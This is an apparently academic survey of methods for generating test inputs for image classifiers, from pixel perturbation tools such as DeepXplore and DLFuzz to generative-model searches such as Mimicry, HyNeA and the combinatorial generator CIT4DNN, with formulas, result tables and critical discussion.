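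Having people label the images directly comes closest to measuring S(x′), but people are expensive and make mistakes. Weißl and colleagues recruited 30 people for each dataset and kept the roughly 20 who passed an attention check. Participants could choose several classes, or they could choose "not applicable", since some generated images have no correct label. Tramèr and colleagues add a "garbage class" for such images in their formal definition. If an image belongs in that class, or if people cannot agree on its label, the tester cannot count any of the network's answers as right or wrong.

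### DeepXplore

DeepXplore and DLFuzz are two early generators that alter existing images. DeepXplore needs at least two networks trained for the same task.

1. It takes a seed that all the networks assign to the same class c, such as a picture of a red car.
2. It chooses one network j at random and one neuron n that no test has activated yet.
3. It calculates how to change each pixel to increase the quantity

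   Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ a_n(x)

   where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, the sum runs over all networks except j, and a_n(x) is the output of the chosen neuron. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms.
4. It adjusts these changes to fit a constraint, such as changing all pixels by the same amount.
5. It alters the image by a small step and runs all the networks again. If they now disagree, it saves the image as a test. Otherwise it returns to step 3 with the altered image, choosing a new neuron.

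The first two terms push network j away from "car" while keeping the others at "car". The third raises neuron coverage. The calculation in step 3 resembles training, except that DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

The constraints are supposed to keep the images realistic. One changes all pixels equally to imitate brighter or dimmer light. Another confines the changes to one rectangle, as if something were covering part of the lens, and a third darkens several tiny squares to imitate dirt. With the lighting constraint and 2,000 seeds per run, DeepXplore found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements for each of three MNIST classifiers. In a driving example, a network correctly steered left in one picture but steered right into a guardrail in a slightly darker version.

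Because DeepXplore looks for inputs on which networks disagree, it works poorly on networks that are very similar. Pei and colleagues tested it on pairs of small MNIST classifiers, varying how many of the 60,000 training images differed between the two. DeepXplore took 257 steps on average to find a disagreement when 10,000 images differed, but found none within 1,000 steps when only one did. A search that finds nothing may therefore show only that the networks are alike.

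### DLFuzz

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed the need for a second network. DLFuzz takes an image and notes the network's answer, c. It then calculates how to change the pixels to increase

Σ p_i(x) − p_c(x) + λ Σ a_n(x)

The first sum adds up the network's probabilities for the four most likely classes after c. The last sum adds up the outputs of ten selected neurons, by default ones that earlier tests activated often. Increasing the whole expression moves the image towards the decision boundary, the set of inputs for which two or more classes tie for the highest probability.

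DLFuzz makes a few small changes in this direction and checks the network's answer after each one. If the answer is no longer c, it records a failure and stops working on that seed. It also keeps an altered image as a further seed if the image raises neuron coverage enough and is within a distance of 0.02 of the original, so one original image can lead to several failures.

DLFuzz uses a change in prediction as its test oracle. Guo and colleagues reason that if a network gives different answers before and after an invisible change to an image, at least one answer must be wrong. This holds only if the image still shows the same thing, so they inspected all 366 images that DLFuzz had produced and found none that had changed identity. The changes were on average about 90% smaller than DeepXplore's. This supports reusing the original image's correct answer after changes this small, though Guo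 and colleagues were checking their own tool and had used only 20 random seed images for each network.

### Security testing or functional testing?

Guo and colleagues describe DLFuzz as a way to obtain rare inputs. The inputs are rare in the sense that a camera would almost never produce the exact pattern of noise that DLFuzz adds. In their opening example, a network classifies a school bus as an ostrich after a change nobody can see. The bus itself is still ordinary, so the test gives no information about how the network handles unusual buses.

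Riccio and Tonella argue that tools of this kind are more relevant to security testing than to functional testing. An attacker can add carefully chosen noise to a picture, but similar corruption rarely occurs in ordinary use unless the camera is faulty. They also point out that small changes keep the generated inputs close to the seeds. For example, a generator that starts from upright zeros and makes only tiny changes will probably never produce a thick, slanted zero.

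The argument is stronger against DLFuzz than against DeepXplore. Dim light and dirty lenses occur in ordinary use, and a car that steers into a guardrail when the picture gets slightly darker has a fault that matters even without an attacker. Weißl and colleagues reply that DeepXplore's images can contain unnatural lighting or artificial marks at the corners, so they may not represent real conditions either.

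DeepXplore belongs with robustness tests mainly because it alters existing pictures without changing what they show. It does not quite fit the definition, since it never compares a network's answer with the seed's label and sets no ε. *TESTNAV* (2026) also notes that DeepXplore's coverage criterion does not measure whether the generated inputs stay close to the originals.

### Cases that are hard to classify

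DeepTest, another early tool, adds simulated rain and fog to road photographs. Weißl and colleagues count it as a robustness tool because it modifies existing pictures. The expected steering angle comes from the original photograph, but the change to the picture is not small. Blending a photograph half and half with white raises the brightness of a dark grey road from 0.3 to 0.65, a change of 0.35, which exceeds the limit of 0.3 on MNIST. Fog is also a standard example of covariate shift, since the road is the same and the conditions are new. DeepTest therefore checks generalisation, but it reuses the original steering angle as the correct answer, which is valid only while a driver could still see the bend through the fog.

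The same rotation can be safe for one image and unsafe for another. A 6 turned by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so a test that still expects "6" records a failure when the network correctly answers "9". A 0 or an 8 keeps its label when turned upside down. The angle also matters, since a 6 turned by 10 degrees is still a 6 but may have no clear label somewhere between 10 and 180 degrees. A tester can limit the angle, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they treated only small rotations as safe, or write a different rule for each digit. With the rule "a 6 turned upside down is a 9", the rotated image can even serve as a functional test, because the tester knows its correct answer.

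A third difficulty is that an alteration can be small in a latent space but large in pixels. Mimicry uses a StyleGAN, a type of generative adversarial network (GAN) that divides its latent vector into layers. In StyleGAN2, the version used for most of the datasets, the first three layers control overall shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones affect mainly colour. A slight change in the early layers may move an outline and alter many pixels at once. Suppose the stroke of a 1 is 3 pixels wide and 20 tall, and a latent change moves it 3 pixels to the right. Sixty white pixels turn black and 60 black ones turn white, a straight-line distance of √120 ≈ 11. The 3 that Tramèr and colleagues turned into a 5 needed changes to only 20 pixels, a distance of at most √20 ≈ 4.5. Any pixel limit that excluded the 5 would also exclude the moved 1, even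 though the 1 keeps its label. Whether a test counts as "within ε" depends on whether the tester measures distance in pixels or in the latent space.

A test that uses a generative model can still be a robustness test. LATTE creates new pictures by moving a seed's latent vector part of the way towards an image of another class. In its single-network mode, it counts any change of prediction as a fault, so its oracle is that of a robustness test. Duan and colleagues start only from seeds that the network classifies correctly, so the remaining doubt is whether the new picture still shows the same class. When they moved further from the seed, LATTE reported more failures, but the pictures also became less similar to their seeds, as measured by a separate image-recognition network. Past the halfway point, the pictures increasingly resembled the other class. Some of the additional failures may therefore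 be correct predictions for pictures whose class has changed.

In all four cases, the source of the expected answer is a better guide than whether the image was made by perturbation or generation, because the source determines what could make a reported failure false.

### Are functional tests inside the training distribution?

Weißl and colleagues describe functional tests in two ways that seem to contradict each other. Early in the paper, they call them new inputs that "deviate from the original training distribution" and target the long tail. Later, they call them "new, valid, in-distribution inputs" used to evaluate how well a network generalises.

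The later description fits Mimicry better. Its generative model learns from the same data as the classifier, so it imitates the training distribution. Weißl and colleagues also treat staying within the distribution as an advantage of Mimicry, and criticise two other generators for producing corrupted or out-of-distribution images on complex datasets. The long tail fits this reading too, since it consists of rare kinds of input that the distribution contains. The early description makes sense if "training distribution" means the training examples themselves, since a new image can differ from those and still plausibly come from the same source.

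However, an image from a generative model is not necessarily typical of the data the model learned from. Mimicry, for example, mixes the latent vectors of two classes to reach the decision boundary. This may produce an image that would almost never occur in the training distribution, such as one halfway between a car and a truck.

Neither description works as a definition. A functional test needs a valid input with a known correct answer, and such inputs exist both inside and outside the data distribution. Tramèr and colleagues make the same point formally by assuming that people can agree on labels for some inputs with zero probability under the data distribution, partly because datasets are often cleaned-up selections of natural inputs. MNIST digits, for instance, are all centred and the same size, so a digit drawn in the corner of the frame is easy to read but practically impossible under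 that distribution. It would be a fair functional test for a classifier whose users do not centre their digits, but not if another program always centres them first. Testers should therefore state separately whether an input is valid and whether it is in distribution, because failures on unusual MNIST digits and on off-centre digits call for different explanations.

### One scale or two kinds?

There is a good case for treating robustness tests and functional tests as two ends of one scale. Diochnos and colleagues define the error-region risk at radius r as

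Risk_r = Pr[there is an x′ within distance r of x such that f(x′) ≠ S(x′)]

where x comes from the data distribution. At r = 0 this is the ordinary error rate, which held-out data estimate. At a small r it measures robustness, and as r grows it takes in inputs that look less and less like their seeds. The same formula covers the whole range, and nothing in it marks the point where one kind of test ends and the other begins.

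They also prove that accuracy and robustness can be closely connected. If the inputs are random strings of 10,000 bits and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, then for half of all strings, flipping about 117 well-chosen bits is enough to produce a string that the classifier gets wrong. For 99% of strings, about 234 flips are enough. This holds for every classifier and every classification problem on such strings. Almost every input is therefore close to a mistake, so robustness can be poor simply because accuracy is not perfect. Diochnos and colleagues caution that the proof does not cover images, whose pixels are far from random.

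The recent papers TestifAI and TESTNAV both describe robustness testing as shifting the input distribution while preserving the correct answer, which is close to what other authors call testing generalisation.

A single scale of distance measures the size of a change but not its direction, which also matters. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) uses the idea of a data manifold, the thin region of the space of all images that contains the realistic ones. Ordinary adversarial examples leave this region, so a zero with imperceptible noise may be off the manifold although it is very close to its seed. A heavily slanted zero is on the manifold but far from any upright one. A search restricted to the manifold can also find adversarial examples, and a network's robustness to these on-manifold examples is clearly related to how well it generalises.

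Tramèr and colleagues found that the more robust an MNIST classifier was to small pixel changes, the more often its labels differed from people's on images altered to show a different digit. Training had made the classifiers insensitive to changes of a certain size, including some that turn one digit into another. Ranking these classifiers by robustness score alone would therefore put them in the wrong order for reading altered digits. Distance from the seed can still be a useful scale within one kind of change, such as rotation or fog, as long as the tester also reports where the expected answers came from and how far from the seed they remain reliable.

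## How generators search for new inputs that a network gets wrong

To test a classifier on thick, slanted zeros, a tester needs a program that can draw them. Some generators edit an explicit description of the image, such as the outline of a digit. Others change the latent vector that a generative model turns into an image. Most generators try many changes and keep those that bring the classifier closer to a mistake.

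A generative model often learns from the same images as the classifier, so it may be no better at generating unfamiliar inputs than the classifier is at classifying them.

### Editing a description of the input

DeepJanus, a generator built by Riccio and Tonella, converts a digit from pixels into a vector drawing, in which control points set the shape of the lines and curves. It moves some of the points slightly, converts the drawing back into pixels and runs the classifier on the result. Weißl and colleagues describe its goal as finding pairs of inputs that are close to each other but that the classifier treats differently.

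Suppose the seed is a 5. Moving the loose end of its lower curve upwards gradually closes the loop, until the classifier labels the drawing a 6. The last drawing labelled 5 and the first labelled 6 form a pair on either side of the decision boundary. The label 6 is a mistake if people still read that drawing as a 5.

DeepHyperion, a related generator, looks for the kinds of input that cause failures. It sorts inputs by features people can name and measure. For handwritten digits, a tester might choose slant and stroke thickness and divide each into ten ranges, which gives a grid of 100 cells. The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, alters a digit and measures its features to find its cell. It keeps the new digit if the cell is empty or if the new digit is closer to being misclassified than the one already there. At the end, each filled cell holds the most failure-prone digit found for that combination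 of features.

MAP-Elites suits the search for thick, slanted zeros because it keeps a candidate for every cell of the grid it reaches. A search that only counts failures may never reach the cells for those zeros if failures are easier to find elsewhere. An empty cell in MAP-Elites means only that the search didn't produce a digit of that kind.

Neither program needs a generative model, so the training images do not limit what it can draw. A tester can slant a zero further than any zero in MNIST by moving its control points. But control points describe only shape. DeepJanus's digits consist of pure black and white pixels, while MNIST digits have grey edges, so a classifier might react to the sharper edges as well as to the new shape.

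The more serious limit is that someone has to design the description by hand, and nobody has a workable list of control points for a photo of a dog in a garden. For this reason, Weißl and colleagues could not run DeepJanus on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. It was already slow on the house numbers in SVHN, where 15,000 search steps took 105 seconds on average, compared with 4 seconds on MNIST. DeepJanus's edits depend on certain patterns in the vector drawing, and the search takes longer when an image lacks them.

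### Mutation and crossover in a latent space

SINVAD, built by Kang, Feldt and Yoo, replaces the control points with the latent vector of a variational autoencoder (VAE), so it needs no hand-made description. It uses an evolutionary search:

1. It encodes a test image as a latent vector and makes a population of slightly different copies by adding random noise.
2. It decodes each vector into an image, runs the classifier and scores the image, for example by how likely a wrong answer is.
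3. It keeps the best vectors and combines them by crossover, taking each coordinate at random from one of two parents.
4. It mutates the results by adding more noise and returns to step 2.

If the score stops improving, SINVAD makes its mutations smaller. This helps it approach a nearby boundary, but can end the search early.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, by Maryam and colleagues, uses a similar search with the opposite rule. It scores an image x by

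fitness(x) = p_expected(x) − max p_other(x)

where p_expected is the classifier's probability for the expected class and the maximum runs over all other classes. An image of a zero that gets 0.7 for "0" and 0.2 for "6" scores 0.5. A negative score means that the classifier has changed its answer. Each round keeps the ten best of 25 vectors and mutates their offspring with

z′ = z + δε

where ε is random noise and δ is the step size. If the best score does not improve, the program doubles δ to escape the dead end, and it resets δ after the next improvement.

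Large steps could move a vector far from any the generative model was trained on. The program therefore clamps each vector, limiting every coordinate to the range observed during training. Preliminary experiments suggested that clamping was essential for keeping the images valid.

However, clamping is a loose limit. In a model with 100 standard normal coordinates, such as the one that Maryam and colleagues used for MNIST, values beyond 4 are very rare. A vector with every coordinate equal to 4 would satisfy a limit of 4, but its length is 40, while practically all sampled vectors have lengths between 8 and 12. The model would still turn that vector into an image, so a latent search can leave the training distribution, at least as measured by typicality. It is difficult to do this and still produce an image that has a right answer.

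Crossover could combine a slanted zero with a thick one to produce a zero that is both, if one coordinate controlled slant and another controlled thickness. But one coordinate often affects several features, and SINVAD's population descends from a single seed, so its parents are all variations on the same zero.

### VAE, GAN or diffusion model?

Maryam and colleagues ran the same search with a VAE, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model. They started from 100 seeds for each task and discarded those the classifier did not assign to the expected class. Two people judged each failure, and an image counted as valid only if both assigned it to some class. The table shows how many valid failures still belonged to their seed's class when the search used its larger initial step.

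| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| SVHN | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 | 44 | 63 |

The simpler models did better on digits, and the diffusion model did better on photographs. The paper's text reports that the diffusion model outperformed the GAN by up to 32 times on CIFAR-10, but the counts of 37 and 5 give a ratio of about seven. The VAE did poorly on ImageNet mainly because its initial images were bad. Only 14 of its 100 teddy bear images were usable as seeds.

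The models differed in their training data as well as their type, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model type. The VAEs and GANs learned from the classifier's training set. The diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, had learned from a vast collection of captioned web pictures before Maryam and colleagues adapted it to each task. Its better results on photographs may be due as much to those pictures as to the diffusion method. The web pictures did not help with MNIST, possibly because the model had to adapt from colour pictures to greyscale digits. Stable Diffusion was also slow, taking almost two seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with about 20 milliseconds for the GAN.

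### Changing a generator's early layers

The programs above change the vector that goes into the generative model. Feature Perturbations, the method in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, by Dunn and colleagues, also changes what happens inside it. As in Mimicry's StyleGAN, the early layers mainly control large-scale properties such as shape, so the method adds an adjustment to the output of each of them:

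oᵢ = gᵢ(oᵢ₋₁) + pᵢ

Here gᵢ is the i-th layer, oᵢ₋₁ is the output of the layer before it and pᵢ is the adjustment. Dunn and colleagues adjusted the first six of the generator's 18 layers. The remaining layers turn the altered output into a coherent picture. For example, an adjustment can move a dog across a lawn, and the remaining layers fill the space it leaves with grass.

All adjustments start at zero. The program then calculates how to change them to reduce

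L(p) = max_{y≠t} f_y(x) − f_t(x) + c

where f_y(x) is the classifier's confidence in class y, t is a chosen wrong class and c is a margin. It stops when L falls below zero, because the classifier then prefers the wrong class by more than c. Unlike SINVAD, this method needs access to the inside of the classifier to calculate the changes.

Dunn and colleagues checked whether the method finds real faults by planting some in ImageNet classifiers. They retrained the classifiers on biased collections of several hundred pictures, so that each learned to tell two classes apart by an irrelevant feature. One learned to call a building a palace under a clear sky and a castle under a cloudy one. They then generated 100 tests in each direction between the two classes and counted how many visibly changed the irrelevant feature in a way that revealed the fault, for example by adding clouds when a "palace"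 became a "castle".

| Classes | Planted feature | First class to second | Second class to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, husky | Snow or grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace, castle | Clear or cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Screen, monitor | Switched on or off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver, ballpoint pen | Direction of slope | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug, cup | Side of the handle | 15% | 16% |
| Alp, volcano | Strong or weak colour | 94% | 88% |
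| German shepherd, golden retriever | Tongue in or out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange, lemon | Leaves or no leaves | 69% | 11% |

Methods that make invisible changes to pixels cannot add clouds or remove leaves, so they would score zero here. Dunn and colleagues judged the pictures themselves, which may have introduced bias. They also tested an accurate classifier with no planted fault and found at least 200 failures for each pair of classes, but could not explain those failures by a single feature that people would name. Planted faults may therefore be easier to recognise than natural ones.

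The oranges and lemons example shows that the generator limits which faults the tests can find. The classifier had learned one rule about leaves, but the tests revealed it far more often with oranges than with lemons, probably because the generator could easily remove leaves around an orange but seldom add them around a lemon. GANs can also fail to learn whole kinds of image in their training data, a problem called mode dropping. A test generator may then cover less than the training distribution and fail to reveal faults that depend on the missing kinds of image.

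Dunn and colleagues also checked whether the failures they found differ in kind from those caused by tiny pixel changes. They gave tests made for an ordinary classifier to two classifiers trained to resist such pixel changes. These were right on 56% and 53% of the pixel-based tests but only 27% and 24% of the feature-based ones. Wrong labels may explain some of this gap, since people had judged that only about 80% of similar feature-based images kept the class of their seed. But a classifier that was right about all of those would score around 80%, so wrong labels cannot account for most of the errors.

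### Mixing two classes

If a classifier gives a 5 a small probability of being a 6, the boundary between 5 and 6 is probably closer than the boundary between 5 and 1. Mimicry uses this to decide where to search. It asks its StyleGAN for an image of a chosen class, runs the classifier and takes the second most likely class as the target. It then generates an image of the target class and mixes the two latent vectors layer by layer:

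w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w_g

Here w₀ and w_g are the latent vectors of the original and target images, and κ holds a separate weight between 0 and 1 for each layer. If the original is a blue car and the target is a white truck, weights of 1 in the early layers and 0 in the last ones give roughly a white car, and the opposite weights give a blue truck.

An evolutionary search looks for good values of κ, with two objectives. The first is to minimise

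|p₀ − p_g| / (p₀ + p_g)

where p₀ and p_g are the classifier's probabilities for the original and target classes. If a picture gets 0.90 for "5" and 0.06 for "6", the value is 0.875. At 0.48 and 0.47 it is about 0.01, so the classifier is almost undecided. The target can change during the search if another class turns out to be closer.

The second objective rewards novelty, measured as the distance between sets of weights rather than between images. Two very different sets of weights might produce almost the same greyscale digit if they differ only in the layers that control colour. On CIFAR-10, the novelty objective also pushed many weights towards 0 or 1, so the search came close to swapping whole layers between the two images.

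Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD and DeepJanus on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, ten ImageNet classes and FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). Each program had to produce ten tests per class, using at most 15,000 classifier predictions per test. The main measure of control was the escape ratio, the share of tests where the original class was no longer among the classifier's two most likely answers. Such a test has moved off the boundary the tester wanted to examine.

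| Dataset | Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| FashionMNIST | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.30 | not applicable |
| ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.59 | not applicable |

Mimicry's advantage grows as the images become more complex. Its tests were also closer to the boundary in all eight comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Its coverage of different target classes was significantly better in only three of the eight. SINVAD's stopping rule may explain part of its poor result. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, SINVAD kept shrinking its mutations and stopped after the minimum number of steps, leaving most of its budget unused. Mimicry used far more computation, taking about 79 seconds per 15,000 steps on MNIST and 413 on ImageNet, while SINVAD took 3 and 8.

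A low escape ratio means that the classifier is uncertain between the intended classes, but people may see neither class in the picture. People recognised some class in 97% of Mimicry's MNIST images and 71% of its ImageNet images, but they saw the original or the target class in only 25% of the ImageNet images. SINVAD did slightly better, at 31%, because it mostly blurs an existing photograph and leaves the object recognisable. Mimicry can combine features of a shark and a hen, for example, into an object that resembles neither.

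Many of these mixtures have no clear correct label, so low confidence is reasonable when a classifier is given a mixture of a shark and a hen.

### Shorter and more selective searches

Mimicry needs thousands of predictions for each test. Newer generators are designed to find a failure with fewer predictions or with smaller changes to the image.

LATTE does without the search. It moves the seed's latent vector towards that of an anchor, an existing image from another class:

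z′ = z_seed + (E/10)(z_anchor − z_seed)

At the default setting of E = 3, this is the same as mixing with a constant weight of 0.7 on the seed. A VQ-VAE then turns the new vector into an image, using its learned codebook. LATTE gets no feedback from the classifier during mixing and relies on trying many anchors.

In Duan and colleagues' comparison, LATTE found 2,982 changed predictions for an MNIST classifier, while Mimicry found 2,451 and SINVAD 322. LATTE's images also stayed closest to their seeds, and it took about 9 seconds to produce and check 10,000 tests, compared with Mimicry's 38. The ranking was the same for all six classifiers, but the failure rates are hard to interpret. The paper describes a budget of 10,000 tests for each of 100 seeds, which would make a million tests, but it reports times for 10,000, so 2,982 failures could mean a rate of 0.3% or 30%. It also gives two failure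 counts for another MNIST classifier, over 4,300 and 2,875, at what appears to be the same setting.

Duan and colleagues also counted disagreements between two MNIST classifiers on a total of 10,000 images. LATTE produced 2,756 disagreements, compared with 264 for SINVAD and 718 for CIT4DNN, which is designed to find rare combinations of features.

LATTE's images are tied to the training data because the VQ-VAE's decoder builds each one from a list of entries learned during training. LATTE can therefore only create new arrangements of those entries.

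Chen, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, took the opposite approach to mixing whole images. Their generator, Detect, changes one feature at a time. It uses a StyleGAN with 9,088 internal channels, many of which control a single visible property, such as eyebrow height. Detect works as follows:

1. It generates a face and calculates which channels most affect the classifier's score, for example for the class "wearing glasses".
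2. It changes these channels one by one and keeps those that cause a large drop in the score.
3. A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, compares the faces before and after each change and decides whether the glasses themselves changed.
4. If they did, Detect searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, and the vision-language model labels the new image.

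This makes failures easier to interpret. If a classifier stops detecting glasses when the eyebrows are raised, it has relied on the wrong feature, because the glasses are still there. Chen and colleagues studied two classifiers that were both over 99% accurate at detecting glasses. They found that about 65% of the channels that influenced one classifier concerned glasses, compared with only 41% for the other, which reacted more to lighting and the width of the face.

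Chen and colleagues also compared Mimicry with a simpler version of Detect that leaves out the vision-language model. Detect took 1 to 4 seconds per test, while Mimicry took 12 to 97. Detect came much closer to the boundary for glasses, but Mimicry came closer for cars, and there was no clear difference for dog breeds. Changing a single feature may be enough to hide a pair of glasses but not to confuse a robust car detector.

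They then retrained the last layer of one glasses classifier partly on generated faces. Its accuracy on other faces from the same generator rose from 93.5% to 100%, while its accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed at 99.7%. This result does not show that the classifier improved on unfamiliar faces from other sources.

Diffusion models produce better pictures than StyleGAN, but repeating their slow process thousands of times for each test is expensive. Weißl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, introduced HyNeA to reduce the number of repetitions. HyNeA leaves the diffusion model unchanged and attaches a trainable copy of some of its layers, which adds corrections to the picture as it forms. These corrections start at zero, so the first picture is an ordinary sample. HyNeA then adjusts the copy to reduce

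‖x′ − x‖ − log p_t(x′)

where x is the first picture, x′ is the new one and p_t is the classifier's probability for a chosen wrong class t. The first term keeps the pixels similar and the second pushes the classifier towards t. HyNeA repeats this training from the beginning for every test.

On ten ImageNet classes, HyNeA needed about 25 predictions per test, while Mimicry needed about 2,500. All of HyNeA's tests changed the classifier's answer to the intended class. People said the original object was still present in 79% of HyNeA's pictures, compared with 29% for Mimicry and 46% for the diffusion-based search by Maryam and colleagues. These percentages come from only 20 valid sets of answers, and people saw pictures from the diffusion-based search for only two of the ten classes.

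Mimicry's escape ratio in this study was between 0.12 and 0.52, where lower is better. This is not comparable with the 0.07 in its own evaluation on ImageNet, because Weißl and colleagues replaced Mimicry's objectives with HyNeA's and used a stricter definition based only on the most likely answer. The search by Maryam and colleagues had ratios of 0.75 to 0.84, but the measure counts failures to reach a specific target class, and that search accepts any wrong class.

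HyNeA works on more kinds of task than Mimicry. On photographs of faces with attributes such as "smiling", HyNeA always changed the chosen prediction, but Mimicry succeeded only 1% of the time because the generator had no separate classes to mix. HyNeA could also make a detector miss cars and other objects in generated street scenes. However, it penalises pixel changes, which makes it similar to robustness testing. The first picture is new, but the failing picture differs little from it, so the search explores only inputs close to an ordinary sample.

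### How the training data limit the generator

MNIST contains slanted zeros and thick zeros, so a generator trained only on MNIST may be able to draw a zero that is both, even if no training image is. Maryam and colleagues make the general point that generative models can blend learned features in ways absent from the training data. But a generator that blends handwritten digits is unlikely to produce a typed 7, and none of the searches above would favour a typed 7 over any other input the network gets wrong.

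Testers also use techniques that pull the generator back towards common images. One is truncation, which moves a latent vector towards the average:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w̄ is the average latent vector and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. This is Mimicry's mixing formula with the average in place of the target image. At ψ = 1 the vector stays the same, and at ψ = 0.5 it moves halfway to the average.

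*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) measures how truncation affects tests made by mixing classes. People checked whether 25 generated images at each setting were valid. The paper defines diversity as the average perceptual difference between the valid images.

| ψ | MNIST, valid | MNIST, diversity | CIFAR-10, valid | CIFAR-10, diversity |
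|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 44% | 0.194 | 52% | 0.424 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.215 | 64% | 0.400 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 68% | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 0.143 | 64% | 0.338 |

With only 25 images per setting, small differences mean little, but moderate truncation seems to make more images valid but also more alike. On FashionMNIST, 92% were valid without truncation, so there was little room to improve. A tester looking for rare inputs may lose more from truncation than the diversity figures indicate. A thick, slanted zero is unusual because it is far from the average zero in both thickness and slant, and truncation tends to reduce such differences.

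Truncation can also reveal failures without mixing. In one MNIST example, a picture that people could not read became legible at ψ = 0.55, and the classifier misread it. Merabishvili and colleagues conclude that mixing finds more faults than truncation alone, but in their FashionMNIST results, truncation alone produced 25 valid failures from 93 seeds, while the most efficient version of mixing produced 22 from 169. The failures found by truncation alone involve fairly ordinary images, so they are useful for checking correctness but reveal little about unfamiliar inputs.

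Training the generator on a broader set of images is a more promising way to widen the range of images it can produce. Chen and colleagues started with StyleGANs trained on large collections of faces, dogs and cars, then adapted them to each task with a few thousand pictures. They chose this design because training a generator only on the classifier's data usually limits the range of features it learns, though they did not measure this effect. Adapting the generator to the task data may also undo some of the benefit by making its output more like the images the classifier has already seen.

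The usual quality measures also favour pictures that resemble the training data. In the HyNeA study, people's ratings of realism agreed closely with a score called FID, which measures how far a set of generated pictures differs from a set of real ones, so Weißl and colleagues used FID in place of human ratings on other datasets. But the real pictures come from the same dataset as the classifier's training data. If every real zebra in that dataset stood on a savannah, a set of realistic pictures of zebras in snow would get a poor score. A tester who tunes a generator by FID alone may therefore remove the unfamiliar conditions that a test of generalisation needs.

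Sharing training data also gives the generator and the classifier similar weaknesses. The autoencoder that Castro and colleagues trained on thin digits made thick ones thinner, and a classifier trained on the same digits would have had no thick strokes to learn from either. Searching the autoencoder's latent space for longer would probably not reveal this weakness. A tester could find it by drawing the digits as vectors and widening the strokes, or by training the generator on digits from another source.

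## Generating rare combinations of features on purpose

A search for failures tends to find the inputs that the classifier most easily gets wrong, and these may not include the thick, slanted zeros. CIT4DNN (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) is a generator that chooses its tests without running the classifier. It divides the latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE) into intervals and generates images for many combinations of them. The tester sets how rare a region of the latent space the images come from.

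### Covering arrays

The idea comes from testing ordinary software. A program with ten settings and five values for each has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible configurations, which is too many to test. *TestifAI* explains that combinatorial testing assumes most failures depend on only a few factors at once. Testers therefore cover only the combinations of values within each group of t settings, where t is often 2.

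The tests come from a covering array, a table with one row per test and one column per setting. An array has t-way coverage if, whichever t columns you pick, every combination of their values appears in at least one row.

Dola and colleagues illustrate this with zeros that vary in slant and stroke thickness, with each feature divided into ten intervals. For 1-way coverage, every interval of each feature has to appear at least once. Ten rows are enough if the first interval of slant is paired with the first of thickness, the second with the second, and so on. These rows include a thick, slanted zero but no thick, upright one. For 2-way coverage, every interval of slant has to appear with every interval of thickness, which takes 100 rows.

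2-way coverage reduces the number of tests only when there are at least three features, because with two it includes every combination. Three features with two values each have eight combinations, but the following four rows contain every pair of values.

| Stroke | Slant | Size |
|---|---|---|
| thin | upright | small |
| thin | slanted | large |
| thick | upright | large |
| thick | slanted | small |

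A classifier that fails only on zeros that are thick, slanted and large would pass all four tests.

For MNIST, CIT4DNN uses nine latent dimensions with 20 intervals each, which gives 20⁹ = 512 billion combinations. Any three dimensions have 8,000 combinations, so 3-way coverage requires at least 8,000 rows. CIT4DNN produced 14,658 rows for the common part of the latent space. These rows can include at most 9% of the 160,000 combinations of any four dimensions, so the tests could easily miss a fault that depends on four features.

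Testers can apply the same idea to other parts of a system. DeepCT, a tool in the survey by Guo and colleagues, tracks combinations of neuron activations inside the network under test. *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, a project of Virginia Tech and NIST, the US standards institute, also uses combinatorial coverage to check data.

### From a covering array to images

CIT4DNN generates its tests as follows:

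1. It takes a VAE trained on the dataset and keeps the latent dimensions that carry information about the images.
2. It divides each dimension into intervals of equal probability. With 20 intervals, the top one starts at 1.64 and holds 5% of a standard normal distribution.
3. It converts the chosen rarity into a range of distances from the origin. This range forms a shell in the latent space.
4. It builds a covering array, leaving out combinations of intervals that do not reach the shell.
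5. For each row, it draws a random point from the row's intervals. If the point is outside the shell, a constraint solver finds another point that lies in both the same intervals and the shell.
6. The VAE's decoder turns each point into an image.

Building the array is the slow part, but it depends only on the number of dimensions, the number of intervals, t and the chosen rarity, so testers can reuse it for any dataset whose VAE has the same number of dimensions. They can also shuffle the columns to get new tests, because every dimension has the same intervals and the order of the coordinates does not affect the distance from the origin.

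### A worked example in two dimensions

In a standard normal distribution with two dimensions, the chance that a sample lies further than r from the origin is

Pr(distance > r) = e^(−r²/2)

Dola and colleagues target samples whose distances fall inside the middle 99% but outside the middle 97%. With equal tails, the 99% band excludes the furthest 0.5% of samples, so its outer radius is √(−2 ln 0.005) ≈ 3.255. The 97% band excludes the furthest 1.5%, so its outer radius is √(−2 ln 0.015) ≈ 2.898. The shell between these radii holds 1% of all samples.

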